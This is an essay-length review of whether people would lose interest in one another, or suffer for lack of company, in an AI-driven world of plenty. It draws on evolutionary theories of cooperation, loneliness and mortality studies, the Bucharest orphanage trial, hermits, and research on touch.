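Setting aside the claims about plenty and density, people who have no recognised place in any group may still withdraw from others even when they are well fed. Children who grow up among such people may never learn to take a place themselves. Distillations attributes a similar lesson to Calhoun, that social animals need meaningful roles, but calls even this a stretch because humans can find meaning in many ways besides having children or dominating a small hierarchy. That is a good reason to doubt that roles would run out for everyone, though some people could still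 fail to find one.

The parallel is still loose. The mice that held territories drove the others off by biting them. A young woman who cannot get a job because machines do it more cheaply has also lost a place, but nobody is attacking her. If fear and injury caused most of the harm to the mice, her situation has little in common with theirs.

Only evidence about people can settle how much lacking a role matters in itself. Ordinary unemployment is an imperfect test, because people who lose their jobs usually lose income too, and they violate the social norm of working. A better test would compare people who all have a secure income and no job, but only some of whom have other roles, such as in a family, a congregation or a club. If plenty itself is harmful, both groups should decline, but if the harm comes from lacking a role, the people with roles should do well and the others badly.

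Such a comparison could still mislead, since people who are already withdrawn are less likely to join anything. Researchers could avoid this problem by offering roles to randomly chosen isolated people and checking whether they recovered more often than the rest. Most of the mice that Marsden moved to uncrowded pens did not recover. To test whether the damage passes to the next generation, researchers would also have to follow children whose parents had enough money but no job, and see whether they grew up able to make friends, raise families and take on responsibilities.

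## What follows if human sociality evolved for survival

The fear of decay can also be based on human evolution rather than on mice. On this argument, people became social because nobody could survive alone, so they will have no reason to seek one another out once machines keep everyone alive. The leading accounts of human sociality broadly support the claim about why people became social, though they differ on what people needed one another for.

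### What people needed one another for

In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues (Tomasello, Melis et al., 2012) propose that early humans became cooperative mainly because they came to depend on foraging together for food. They call this the interdependence hypothesis and model it as a stag hunt. Each hunter can catch hares alone, but catching a stag, which is worth more than the hares, takes two hunters, and both must give up the hares to try. Hunters in that position have a stake in each other's welfare, because a starving partner is no use in the hunt. They also have reason to avoid anyone who takes all the meat, so people who shared would have found partners more easily. Later, as groups competed with each other, each group came to depend on its members, and groups developed common customs, norms and institutions.

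The main evidence comes from comparing children with chimpanzees. In one experiment, two chimpanzees had to pull a rope at the same time to bring a platform of food within reach. They often succeeded when the food lay in two piles. When there was a single pile in the middle, the dominant animal often took everything, and over repeated trials the other stopped helping. Three-year-olds given a similar task worked together in both conditions. Children of that age also divided rewards more equally after earning them together than after working separately side by side or doing nothing. Chimpanzees rarely shared in any of these cases.

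These experiments show that human cooperation is unusual and starts early, but they can't show that foraging caused it. Present-day hunter-gatherers don't fit the hypothesis neatly, since much of their foraging is only loosely collaborative. Tomasello and his co-authors think this is because projectile weapons now let one person do what once took a group.

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy starts with how babies are raised. Other ape mothers provide almost all the care themselves, but human mothers share it with fathers, grandparents and others, who provide about half of it after early infancy, on average across many cultures. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) explain how shared care could have changed babies. Mothers with helpers could have children closer together, so each infant had to compete for the attention of several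 adults, and the infants who were good at reading adults and winning them over did best. At about six weeks, human babies smile at people from a distance, which infant chimpanzees do not do with other chimpanzees. At about nine months, human babies begin to share their interest in an object with someone.

The interdependence hypothesis has trouble explaining this early start, because babies take no part in hunting. Hrdy's account has the opposite weakness, because an ability to win care from grandmothers does little to explain laws and languages. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera therefore combine the two. They propose that mothers who had help with their children could forage more productively, and that the helpers shared in the food. They leave open how shared child care first began.

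In *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020), the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar describes primate groups as protection mainly against predators and secondarily against rivals of the same species. Living at close quarters is stressful, and monkeys and apes keep their groups together by grooming, which takes up as much as a fifth of the day in some species. The slow stroking releases endorphins, the brain's own opioids, according to Dunbar's *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* (2025). But an animal can usually groom only one other at a time, and he estimates that grooming can bond a group of about fifty at most. He argues that humans got past this limit by bonding many people at once, through laughter, singing, dancing and shared meals, and later through stories and religious ritual. His team found that people could bear more pain after such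 activities, which is an effect endorphins would have, and some of the studies confirmed the endorphin release with brain scans or an opioid-blocking drug.

Dunbar is better known for predicting that humans have a natural group size of about 150. He extended to humans a trend among primates, in which species with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tend to live in larger groups. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with newer data. Their preferred analysis gave an average of 69, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 292, which is too wide to be useful. Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, replied that critics wrongly fit one line to all primates when they should use the line for apes. But there are few ape species, so that line is unlikely to yield a precise figure either. Dunbar also cites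 23 studies of actual human networks and communities that support 150, while Lindenfors and colleagues cite others that found very different numbers. The evidence on grooming and endorphins does not depend on whether 150 is right.

Predators, food and child care could all have contributed to human sociality. A tendency to bond inherited from earlier primates could explain why people like company at all, and foraging or shared child care could explain why they cooperate so much more than chimpanzees do.

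### Loneliness as a warning

In the psychologist John Cacioppo and the neuroscientist Stephanie Cacioppo's evolutionary theory, loneliness works like hunger, with its unpleasantness pushing people to repair their relationships. It is unpleasant because an ancestor who did not mind being cut off from the group was likely to die or leave no children. People feel lonely when the company they have falls short of the company they want, so someone can be lonely in a crowd or content alone.

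*A Behavioral Taxonomy of Loneliness in Humans and Rhesus Monkeys* reports that when researchers make people feel lonelier in experiments, those people also feel less safe and become more alert to social threats. This fits the idea that loneliness evolved as a signal when being alone was dangerous. Genetic studies are less informative than they may appear, because heritability concerns differences between people. *Elucidating the genetic basis of social interaction and isolation* used data from more than 450,000 people in Britain and attributed only about 4 per cent of the variation in loneliness to the genetic variants it measured. If natural selection gave nearly everyone the capacity for loneliness, genes could be essential to it and still explain little about why one person is lonelier than another.

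The theory does not easily explain why some people respond to loneliness by withdrawing. *This too shall pass?* describes two opposing motives, one to find company and one to protect oneself from people who might be hostile. A theory that allows for both is hard to refute unless it also specifies when each will prevail. The review *All the Lonely People* gives a partial answer: loneliness at first moves people to reconnect, but if their attempts keep failing, they come to expect rejection and start to avoid others. *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness* likewise describes the response to loneliness as adaptive in the short term and harmful in the long term.

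### What a trait evolved to do and what a person wants

Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but couples who use contraception still desire each other. Few of them were ever thinking about how many descendants they would have. The function of a trait is the effect that made natural selection favour it, whereas a motive is what moves a person now, so a motive can remain unchanged when the trait no longer serves its function.

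The same seems to be true of kindness. Tomasello and his co-authors discuss the "Big Mistake Hypothesis", which tries to explain why people help strangers who will never repay them. Its supporters argue that our ancestors lived in small groups, where most of the people they helped were relatives or could return the favour, and that people today still have the feelings that suited those groups, even among strangers. Tomasello's team favours a different account of how cooperation began, but in that account too, people care about their partners and not only about getting food.

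Experiments on monkeys separate motive from function more directly. Dunbar describes how the zoologist Barry Keverne and others gave monkeys morphine, which acts on the same receptors as endorphins. The monkeys lost interest in grooming. When the researchers instead gave them naloxone, which blocks those receptors, they constantly asked for grooming. The drugs changed the monkeys' behaviour by changing how rewarding grooming was, without changing how much protection a monkey could get from its allies.

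### Would sociality become obsolete?

People draw two conclusions from the premise that sociality evolved for survival, and they can't both be true of the same people at the same time. One, the obsolescence argument, is that people will stop caring about company once machines secure their survival. The other, the mismatch argument, is that people will still need company, or something that came with it, and that a world where AI does most work won't provide it.

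The obsolescence argument confuses function with motive. Sexual desire evolved for reproduction, yet it persists in people who use contraception. Similarly, if Dunbar is right that primates first formed groups mainly for fear of predators, that reason disappeared long ago for most people in towns, yet they still eat together, gossip and fall in love. This is only a rough test, because townspeople still depended on one another for food, work and care, but it does show that a motive can long outlast what may have been its original function.

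A more careful version of the argument would appeal to future evolution. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes over many generations, and an unneeded social instinct might disappear in the same way. That would take far longer than the decades or centuries that people worry about with AI. It would also require sociality to stop affecting how many children people have. Even if machines produced all the food, people who wanted a partner and liked children would presumably still have more descendants than people who wanted neither.

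The morphine experiment suggests a more serious possibility, that people could lose interest in one another without evolving at all. Contraception leaves sexual desire intact because it blocks only the consequence, but morphine supplied the reward, and the monkeys then stopped seeking it from one another. Machines that only kept people fed would be like contraception, because they would leave the desire for company intact. A machine that gave people the feeling of company might be more like morphine. That loss of interest wouldn't depend on the end of scarcity, since it could happen just as easily to someone with a full-time job.

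### Would the need go unmet?

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped in the environment where it evolved does harm in a new one. The usual example is the human taste for sugar, which helped people when sweet food was rare. Human Progress' *The Psychology of an AI Utopia* (2026) applies the idea to abundance. It notes that "humans evolved under conditions of scarcity" and suggests that people may lose their sense of purpose without a struggle to survive.

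The essay offers little evidence that this would happen, since its main illustrations are a children's film, *Wall-E*, and Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. The fact that humans evolved with scarcity also doesn't show that we need it. Humans evolved with intestinal worms and frequent infant deaths too, and few would say we need those. To show that a mismatch is harmful, the essay would need to identify something in the old environment that people still depend on and show that the new one lacks it. Some mismatches are even welcome, and generosity to strangers is one of them if the Big Mistake Hypothesis is right.

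A reader of the essay replied that people have always made new sources of purpose when old ones collapsed. The reader was more worried about the period before new ones develop, when people looking for meaning may turn to extreme or exclusionary movements. This danger seems more realistic than permanent emptiness, though the reader also gave no evidence.

Whether the need for others would go unmet depends on what people evolved to need. Dunbar argues that they need close bonds, and that the main obstacle to maintaining them is time. He estimates that people must be in touch with their five closest friends and relatives at least once a week to keep those relationships stable. People without jobs would have more time for this, so his account gives some reason to expect a post-labour world to be friendlier than today's, provided people still found occasions to meet.

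The interdependence hypothesis is less reassuring. If people came to care about one another because they relied on one another, they may also have evolved a wish to be relied on. That wish might go unsatisfied in a world where nobody had to rely on anyone, even if people had plenty of company. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments tested how children share and work together, not whether they suffer when nobody needs them. In the sharing experiment, three-year-olds became fairer after working together, although neither child depended on the other for a living. A shared task seems to have been enough, which suggests that people might satisfy this wish by setting themselves shared tasks, even ones that machines had made unnecessary.

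### Can the wish for company weaken?

Even if the desire for company outlives its original function, it may still need the right experience to develop properly, as many evolved capacities do. Calhoun thought his last generations of mice had missed the experience they needed. People who never depended on one another might likewise grow up with little interest in company.

But such people would be hard to produce, because every human begins life wholly dependent on others. According to Hrdy, the social motives first serve their function in infancy. A child whose parents live on an income from machines still has to get someone to feed and hold her. Before anyone could grow up without depending on people, adults would have to hand over infant care to machines as well as their jobs, and wealth alone would not force them to.

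Individual friendships between adults weaken easily. According to Dunbar, friends who stop meeting feel measurably less close within a few months, and after about three years without contact even a close friend may be no more than an acquaintance. The wish for company seems more durable than any one friendship. When people fail to phone someone at the usual interval, their next call tends to be about 50 per cent longer, as if to make up for the lapse.

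People who withdraw can also seem to have lost interest in company when they still want it. *A Behavioral Taxonomy of Loneliness* distinguishes preferring little company from feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. A man who stays at home because he expects people to reject him still wants company, and withdrawing makes it harder to get. Another man may stay at home because an hour with friends each week is all he wants. Dunbar suggests that some people have fewer of the brain receptors that respond to endorphins and are satisfied after a few meetings. Counting how often people go out would not distinguish between these two men.

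Dunbar points out that people have to form friendships well before they need help, because trust and a sense of obligation take many hours to build. Practical needs often bring people together before they feel any affection, as when neighbours share a car or mind each other's children. If machines did all such favours, people might want friends as much as ever but have fewer occasions to start making them. Researchers could test this by following similar neighbourhoods as some gained services that replaced these favours. Residents would see less of one another whether they had lost the desire for friends or only the occasions to make them, but they would become lonelier only if the desire remained.

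### Does an origin in survival make friendship only a means?

If people go on wanting friends once survival is secure, friendship could still have value, even if the wish for it evolved because friends helped people survive. A sceptic who dismisses the wish as a leftover, because friendship was only ever a means to survival, seems to commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging something solely by where it came from. Natural selection favoured parents who loved their children because those children survived, but it doesn't follow that a mother loves her daughter as a means to anything.

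Still, origins sometimes matter. Someone who learns that a clock has stopped should doubt the time she read from it, even though it may be right. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues that evolution raises a similar doubt about values, at least under realism, the popular view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after careful reflection.

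Street starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. It did so indirectly, by giving our ancestors basic inclinations, such as the urge to protect their young or to help those who had helped them. Reflective judgements later developed from these inclinations. She suggests that if humans had evolved like social insects, we might see our own survival as good only as far as it was useful to the community. Realists, who believe that truths about value are independent of what people value, must then explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to those truths. Street thinks both of their options fail.

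They can say that evolution's influence on our values has no relation to what is actually valuable. In that case, our values could be right only by luck, and most of our judgements about value are probably false. Careful reflection can't correct them, because people can only test some of their values against others, and the same unreliable process shaped them all.

Realists can instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who perceived the truth about value. Street replies that there is a better scientific explanation. Ancestors who thought they should care for their children did so and left more descendants. This explanation doesn't require the judgement to be true. It also accounts for evolved tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. Realists can hardly explain those tendencies as perceptions of the truth.

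Someone who rejects the value of friendship because of its evolutionary origin can't consistently treat survival as the end that friendship was supposed to serve. No attitude has a plainer evolutionary explanation than the wish to stay alive, so if an evolutionary origin discredits a value, it discredits the value of survival first.

Street thinks the dilemma is a reason to give up realism, but not to conclude that nothing matters. In her view, value depends on the attitudes we have, "however we originally came to have them". On one version of this view, a person has reason to value whatever they would still value after testing all their attitudes against one another. Many people's love of their friends would easily pass this test, but they might have to give up their suspicion of outsiders.

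Realists have several replies. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that evolved moral attitudes could have tracked moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can escape the dilemma whether one particular claim about value is true or false. A similar reply about friendship might start from the claim that it is good for people to enjoy one another's company. Natural selection made people enjoy company because it helped them survive, and people tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If the claim is true, their judgement is correct, and not by luck, even though their ancestors never perceived any truth about value. If it is false, people are mistaken, and a theory that implies this is not absurd. Street could object that realists can justify treating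 the claim as true only by trusting an evolved attitude, when the dispute is about whether to trust such attitudes. Realists could answer that nobody can argue about value without trusting some attitude.

This dispute makes little difference to people who love their friends, since on both Street's view and the realist's, their friendships can be valuable for their own sake. It matters more for someone who has no wish for company. A woman raised by machines might find other people tedious, even after long reflection. A realist can say she is missing something good, but Street can say so only if company matters to something else the woman cares about. In one of Street's examples, a man takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation of his broken leg, but he still has reason to let it heal because he wants to walk. The woman may likewise have reason to seek company if she hopes to have a child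 or wants somebody to understand her.

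## Whether people need other people

The third step of the argument requires that people need company, in the sense that they come to serious harm without it. People may go on wanting company long after they stop depending on it to survive, but that wouldn't show that they need it. Whether the company must also be physically present is a separate question.

### Telling a need from a preference

The psychologists Baumeister and Leary made the best-known case that people need others in *The Need to Belong* (1995). They argue that people need frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a few others, within lasting relationships in which they believe the others care about them. Chatting to a different stranger every day would not meet this need, nor would having a devoted brother who never calls.

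Baumeister and Leary list nine criteria for a fundamental motivation, one of which is that it should operate in almost any circumstances. The desire for company meets this criterion well. When researchers at a summer camp randomly divided boys who had never met into groups, the boys quickly became loyal to their own group. In other experiments, people favoured members of a group that they had joined by lottery a few minutes earlier.

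A fundamental motivation should also not derive from another motive, such as wanting practical help. Babies become attached to the people who look after them long before they can calculate any benefit. Adults finishing a training course promise to hold reunions with people whose help they no longer need, though few of these reunions ever happen.

If people need other people, that need should affect how they feel and think. People are usually distressed by a divorce even when they wanted it. They also organise their memories by relationship, so they tend to store what they know about a husband with what they know about his wife.

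If people need company, they should seek it when they lack it, stop when they have enough, and accept one companion in place of another. Baumeister and Leary therefore expect someone with several close friends to be less eager to make a new one than someone with none. They also expect a new friend or spouse to meet the need as well, in the long run, as the one a person has lost. Many widows would disagree, and Baumeister and Leary concede that new relationships take time to build.

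The evidence for universality is that people in every known society form small face-to-face groups. It is weaker than it sounds, because a society full of groups can still contain people who would be fine without one. Two more criteria are that the motive should influence many kinds of behaviour and that it should help explain history and economics. These measure how useful the idea is to researchers more than how much people need company.

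Baumeister and Leary point out that for something to be a need rather than a want, going without it must cause medical, psychological or behavioural harm beyond passing distress. This is close to Wiggins's categorical sense of "need". A taste for sugar would pass many of their other tests, since people everywhere like sweet food, look for it, think about it and stop when they have had enough. Baumeister and Leary also say that evidence of many people living happy, healthy lives in isolation would prove them wrong.

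The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which proposes three basic needs: autonomy (acting in ways one endorses), competence (being effective at what one does), and relatedness (feeling close to others and cared for by them). Leary and Gabriel (2022) write in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* that the theory's emphasis on relatedness was unusual, because for decades social psychologists mostly studied motives that concern the individual alone, such as self-esteem.

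If the three needs are universal, people should suffer when one goes unmet, even if they or their culture place little value on it. To test this, researchers give the same questionnaires in several countries, check that people understand the questions in the same way, and compare how closely having each need met is linked to well-being. In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues did this with about a thousand young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. The links were similar in all four countries and did not depend on how much a person wanted the need met, as one would expect of needs rather than wants. But the same people rated both their relationships and their well-being, and someone in a good mood may rate both highly. Studies of people who have gone without company provide stronger evidence.

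### Children raised without a family

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project came as close as any study has to an experiment on growing up without close relationships. In 2001 its researchers began recruiting 136 children, on average 22 months old, from six institutions in Bucharest, Romania. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would stay in the institutions and which would go to foster families they had found and trained. They also recruited 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own families, and followed all three groups to age 16.

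Charles Nelson and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 2007 that, at four and a half, children assigned by lot to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to the institution. Children who had never lived in an institution averaged 109, so foster care closed only a small part of the gap. *Early stress exposure* mentions signs that leaving the institution early was especially important. The benefits lasted into adolescence. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports more normal electrical brain activity at the twelve-year follow-up, and *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the foster care group was less irritable at 16.

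Because chance decided who left, differences between the children's parents are unlikely to explain these results. The comparison may understate the effect, because the researchers did not try to keep anyone in an institution and many of the children assigned to institutional care later moved to some kind of family. By about age 12, the children had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* raised some concerns about bias in all six of the project's reports that it assessed.

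The institutions had plenty of people but lacked adults with time for a particular child. In many such places, a few caregivers look after many children on a rigid timetable and leave them alone for long periods. The results therefore fit Baumeister and Leary's claim that contact is not enough without a lasting bond. But a foster family also talks to a child more, plays with her more and gives her more to explore, and the trial cannot separate these benefits from those of the bond. A toddler's need for a devoted caregiver also does not show that adults need friends.

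### A day without company

Isolating adults for years would be unethical, so researchers have studied shorter periods. In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova, Wang and colleagues (2020) had 40 adults with active social lives spend ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction. On another day, the same people went ten hours without food. After the day alone, they felt lonelier and less happy, and they craved company.

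The researchers then scanned the volunteers' brains while they looked at pictures of food and of people enjoying each other's company. A midbrain area involved in motivation responded to the pictures of food after the fast and to the pictures of company after the isolation. Responses in other brain regions differed between the two cravings, according to *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation*, from the US government health agency NCCIH.

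Over a single day, people clearly need company less than food, although Baumeister and Leary thought belonging could be "almost as compelling a need as food". *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* found that going without food increased hunger almost twice as much as going without company increased loneliness. Loneliness kept rising with each hour alone.

People can crave things they don't need, such as cigarettes, and they may also need company without craving it. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* notes that the volunteers in Tomova's experiment who were already chronically lonely craved company less after their day alone, and their midbrains responded less. Long loneliness may reduce the desire for company, or people who find company less rewarding may put less effort into their friendships and end up lonelier. The experiment cannot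 show which explanation is right, but if the first is right, a person who has stopped missing others may still be worse off without them.

### Isolation, loneliness and death

Isolation, or having little contact with others, overlaps surprisingly little with loneliness. *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* (Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the two among more than 400,000 middle-aged and older people in Britain, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

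People with weaker social relationships tend to die earlier. Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton (2010), in *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk*, pooled 148 studies that had followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger relationships had 50 per cent higher odds of surviving. In the average study, 29 per cent of participants died. At that rate, 50 per cent higher odds correspond to about 25 deaths per hundred well-connected people and 33 per hundred poorly connected ones, so the difference in the probability of surviving is much smaller than 50 per cent.

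That is still a large difference, and Holt-Lunstad and her co-authors compared it to the effect of smoking. But where a study gave several estimates, they used the one with the fewest statistical adjustments, so some of the difference may come from poverty or existing illness. They reasonably worried about adjusting too much, because if friends keep a man alive by nagging him to stop smoking, adjusting for smoking hides part of their effect.

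Later reviews mostly find that isolation has a stronger link to death than loneliness does. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) pooled 86 studies of older adults and found a death rate 35 per cent higher among the isolated and 14 per cent higher among the lonely. The 14 per cent may be too high, because the review's tests suggested that studies with unimpressive results had often gone unpublished. An earlier review by Holt-Lunstad's team, summarised in *Loneliness as health risk*, found a much smaller gap, with increases of 29 per cent for isolation and 26 per cent for loneliness.

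Isolation is linked to a higher risk of death among younger adults as well as the old. *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality* (Løvsletten and Brenn, 2024) followed nearly 18,000 Norwegians who were between 25 and 69 when the study began. Over almost thirty years, the death rate was 37 per cent higher among the most isolated women than among the least isolated. For men, the difference was 41 per cent.

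In 2025 the World Health Organization (WHO) Commission on Social Connection estimated that one person in six worldwide is lonely and associated loneliness with 871,000 deaths a year. The report's plain-language summary, *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), describes loneliness as "leading to" these deaths, while WHO's news release, *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), describes it only as "linked to" them. Ending loneliness would prevent all these deaths only if loneliness causes them.

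### How much of the link is causal

Illness can cut people off from others, so some people may be lonely because they are dying and not the other way round. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compared patients who had a diagnosis of loneliness in their medical records with similar patients who did not. The lonely patients' death rate was 52 per cent higher over the first year but only 29 per cent higher over five years. If loneliness mainly harmed people's health slowly, the difference should have grown with time. It shrank instead, which suggests that some of the lonely patients were already gravely ill.

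Researchers can partly get around this problem with Mendelian randomisation, which relies on the fact that children receive a random selection of their parents' gene variants. Some variants make people slightly more prone to loneliness. If loneliness causes heart disease, people with more of these variants should have more heart disease. An illness in later life cannot have changed the genes they were born with. But the method fails if the variants also affect the heart in a way unrelated to loneliness.

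In *Observational and genetic evidence disagree on the association between loneliness and risk* (2024), Liang, Zhou and colleagues followed 476,100 people in Britain for about twelve years. Lonely people were more likely to develop 30 of the 56 diseases the researchers examined. The team had genetic data to test whether loneliness was a cause of 26 of those 30, and found little sign that it was for 20 of them, including heart disease, stroke and type 2 diabetes. The six exceptions were depression, substance abuse, asthma, sleep apnoea, an underactive thyroid and hearing loss. The team concluded that for most diseases loneliness is probably a marker of other risks, such as poverty, smoking and existing depression.

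That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. For ischaemic heart disease, the genetic estimate was a 75 per cent increase in the odds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 203 per cent. It lost statistical significance only after a correction for testing many diseases at once. For anxiety, the interval ran from less than half the odds to sixteen times the odds, which rules out almost nothing. The positive results also call for caution. Loneliness appeared to affect hearing loss but not the reverse, which is odd because one would expect hearing loss to make people lonely. Some of the genetic variants may influence hearing directly, rather than through loneliness.

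Hilliard's team used three methods with different weaknesses: ordinary statistical adjustment, comparisons between siblings, and Mendelian randomisation. All three indicated that loneliness makes people more depressed, less happy, and more likely to have several illnesses at once. Depression also made people lonelier, so each can worsen the other. The team found no consistent effect on particular physical diseases, though their estimates were often too imprecise to rule one out. Lonely people died sooner in the ordinary and sibling comparisons, but the Mendelian randomisation estimate was too imprecise to show whether loneliness affected the risk of death.

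So the claim that loneliness kills in the way smoking does is much less secure than headlines suggest, but the claim that company is a need does not depend on it. Baumeister and Leary's criterion requires medical, psychological *or* behavioural damage, and depression is a serious harm. On that evidence, company meets the criterion for most people.

### How much contact is enough

Baumeister and Leary predict that people need a minimum number of relationships, after which each extra one matters less. They give no number, and nobody seems to have found one. According to NCCIH, a vital question for further research is how much contact, and what kind, would satisfy the craving.

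Holt-Lunstad and colleagues doubted that isolation becomes dangerous only past a sharp threshold, because they found that extreme isolation predicted death no better than broader measures of how connected people were. The weakest predictor was whether people lived alone. Those who lived with others had 19 per cent higher odds of surviving, a difference that could have been due to chance. The strongest predictor was a combined measure of things like marriage, number of friends and participation in groups, on which well-connected people had 91 per cent higher odds of surviving. A woman who lives alone but sings in a choir and sees her sisters every week would score well on this measure. Part of its advantage may be that a detailed questionnaire measures social life more accurately than a single question about who else lives in the house.

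Not all of the contact people need may have to be close. Gabriel (2020), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper*, describes how researchers have widened Baumeister and Leary's original idea from close relationships to social connections of all kinds. If they are right, seeing familiar people at a market or a football ground meets part of the need, and someone with few close relationships could partly make up for it with many acquaintances.

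People also differ in how much company they want, so a fixed amount is unlikely to suit everyone. Isolation and loneliness are only weakly correlated, so the number of visitors someone has is a poor measure of whether she has enough company. Asking whether she feels lonely is better, though it could miss people who have come to want less company.

### People who choose solitude

A contented hermit is the obvious counterexample to the claim that everyone needs other people. Baumeister and Leary accept that the need varies in strength, but they suggest that only an occasional "seriously warped" person could lack it altogether. This is too hasty, because if being happy alone is enough to count as warped, no hermit could ever be evidence against their claim.

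Many hermits are less isolated than they look. Carthusian monks spend most of the day alone in their cells, but they worship together and take a long walk together each week, so they have a lasting bond and regular, if limited, contact. Baumeister and Leary imagine a young man with no family or intimate friends who is satisfied by his part in a radical political movement. They also suggest that feeling cared for may matter more than caring in return. A hermit who feels loved by God might meet that condition, although they were writing about bonds between people. The main mortality review offers no evidence on this, because Holt-Lunstad and her co-authors excluded studies in which the support came from a pet or a higher power.

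Christopher Knight walked into the woods of Maine in 1986 and stayed for 27 years, by his own account speaking hardly a word to anyone. He later told the journalist Michael Finkel that he had not been lonely. He lived on food he stole from holiday cabins, so he depended on other people's work but did without their company. Solitude may have harmed him in ways he could not notice, but there is no good reason to insist that it did. The simpler explanation is that a few adults can do without company, at least if they had it as children.

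Hermits are poor guides to everyone else, because people who try solitude and hate it give it up. Baumeister and Leary said that finding *many* happy and healthy isolated people would refute their claim, and a handful of hermits is far too few. Needs in Wiggins's sense can also vary between people. Insulin is a vital need for some diabetics but not for most people, and company could similarly be a need for nearly everyone but not for Knight.

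Being alone seems to harm people more if they mind it. In Hilliard's genetic analysis, isolation appeared to make people less happy, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for loneliness. A person who is alone but not lonely may therefore avoid much of the emotional harm. He still faces other risks, such as having a stroke with nobody there to get help in time.

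## Whether company has to be bodily and human

If people need the bodily company of other people, the contact must be both physical and with a person. Either requirement could hold without the other. A phone call to a friend involves a person but no touch, while a robot that strokes someone's arm provides touch without a person. Some benefits of company require neither. If a man has a stroke at home, his wife in the next room could call an ambulance, but so could a daughter on a video call or a machine that noticed he had stopped answering.

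### Touch and physical presence

In the 1950s most psychologists believed that babies come to love their mothers because mothers feed them. Harlow (1958) tested this in *The Nature of Love* by giving each of eight newborn rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other was a bare wire frame. Both were warm. Four infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one, but both groups spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother. The infants that fed from the wire mother took less interest in it as they grew.

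The cloth mother also calmed the infant monkeys. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) reports that they ran to her when faced with a mechanical bear beating a drum, whichever mother had fed them. In a strange room they explored and came back to her, but when she was absent they often froze, crouched or screamed.

In later tests, Harlow put the cloth mother under a clear plastic box, so that the infant monkeys could see her but not touch her. They were upset at first, but they soon explored from the box as they had once explored from her body, and were almost as calm as when they could hold her. These infants had already been clinging to her for more than five months, so touch may matter more for forming a bond than for drawing comfort from it later. A boy whose grandmother used to carry him, for example, can be comforted by her voice on the phone. However, the tests involved only a few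 monkeys and lasted three minutes each, so they are weak evidence for this conclusion.

The cloth mother was not alive, so the experiment also bears on whether company must come from one's own kind. Harlow thought the infants loved it as much as other infants loved a real mother, although he had watched only two infants with real mothers. But he later found that many monkeys raised with only a cloth mother could not mate or care for their young normally as adults. They had felt secure with the cloth mother but had not learned from it how to live with other monkeys.

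Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis*, pooled 137 studies comparing people who received touch with people who did not. Adults usually received massage, while newborns were often held skin to skin by a parent. Adults who received touch did better by about half a standard deviation, averaged over outcomes such as pain, anxiety, depression and sleep. Newborns benefited about as much. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because small studies tended to report larger effects and participants knew whether they were being touched.

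Some of the studies used touch from an object or a robot. This helped adults' physical health about as much as human touch did, with an effect of 0.56 standard deviations compared with 0.51 for human touch. It helped mental health less, with an effect of 0.34 compared with 0.58. Skin contact may explain part of that gap, since touch between people also seemed to help mental health more when it was skin to skin, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

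Adults gained as much from the touch of a health professional as from that of a partner, relative or friend, which is some evidence against the idea that touch matters mainly as a sign of affection. Newborns, however, gained more from their parents' touch. The results show that extra touch helps, but not that people come to serious harm without it. Many of the adults were ill, and touch improved the mental health of ill adults more than that of healthy ones.

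Physical presence may also matter without touch. In Dunbar's account, people bond through laughter, song and shared meals. None of these requires touch, but most work best when people are in the same room. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer told Fortune that relationships people form by typing are weaker and bring fewer positive emotions than those they form face to face (Osmonbekov (2026), *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*).

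*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey that asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about their in-person and online-only friendships. Those with strong in-person friendships were lonely less often, but those with strong online-only friendships were no less lonely than those with weak ones. This suggests that meeting in person adds something. But a shy girl may have both weaker friendships at school and more reason to feel lonely, so the survey cannot show that meeting in person reduced loneliness.

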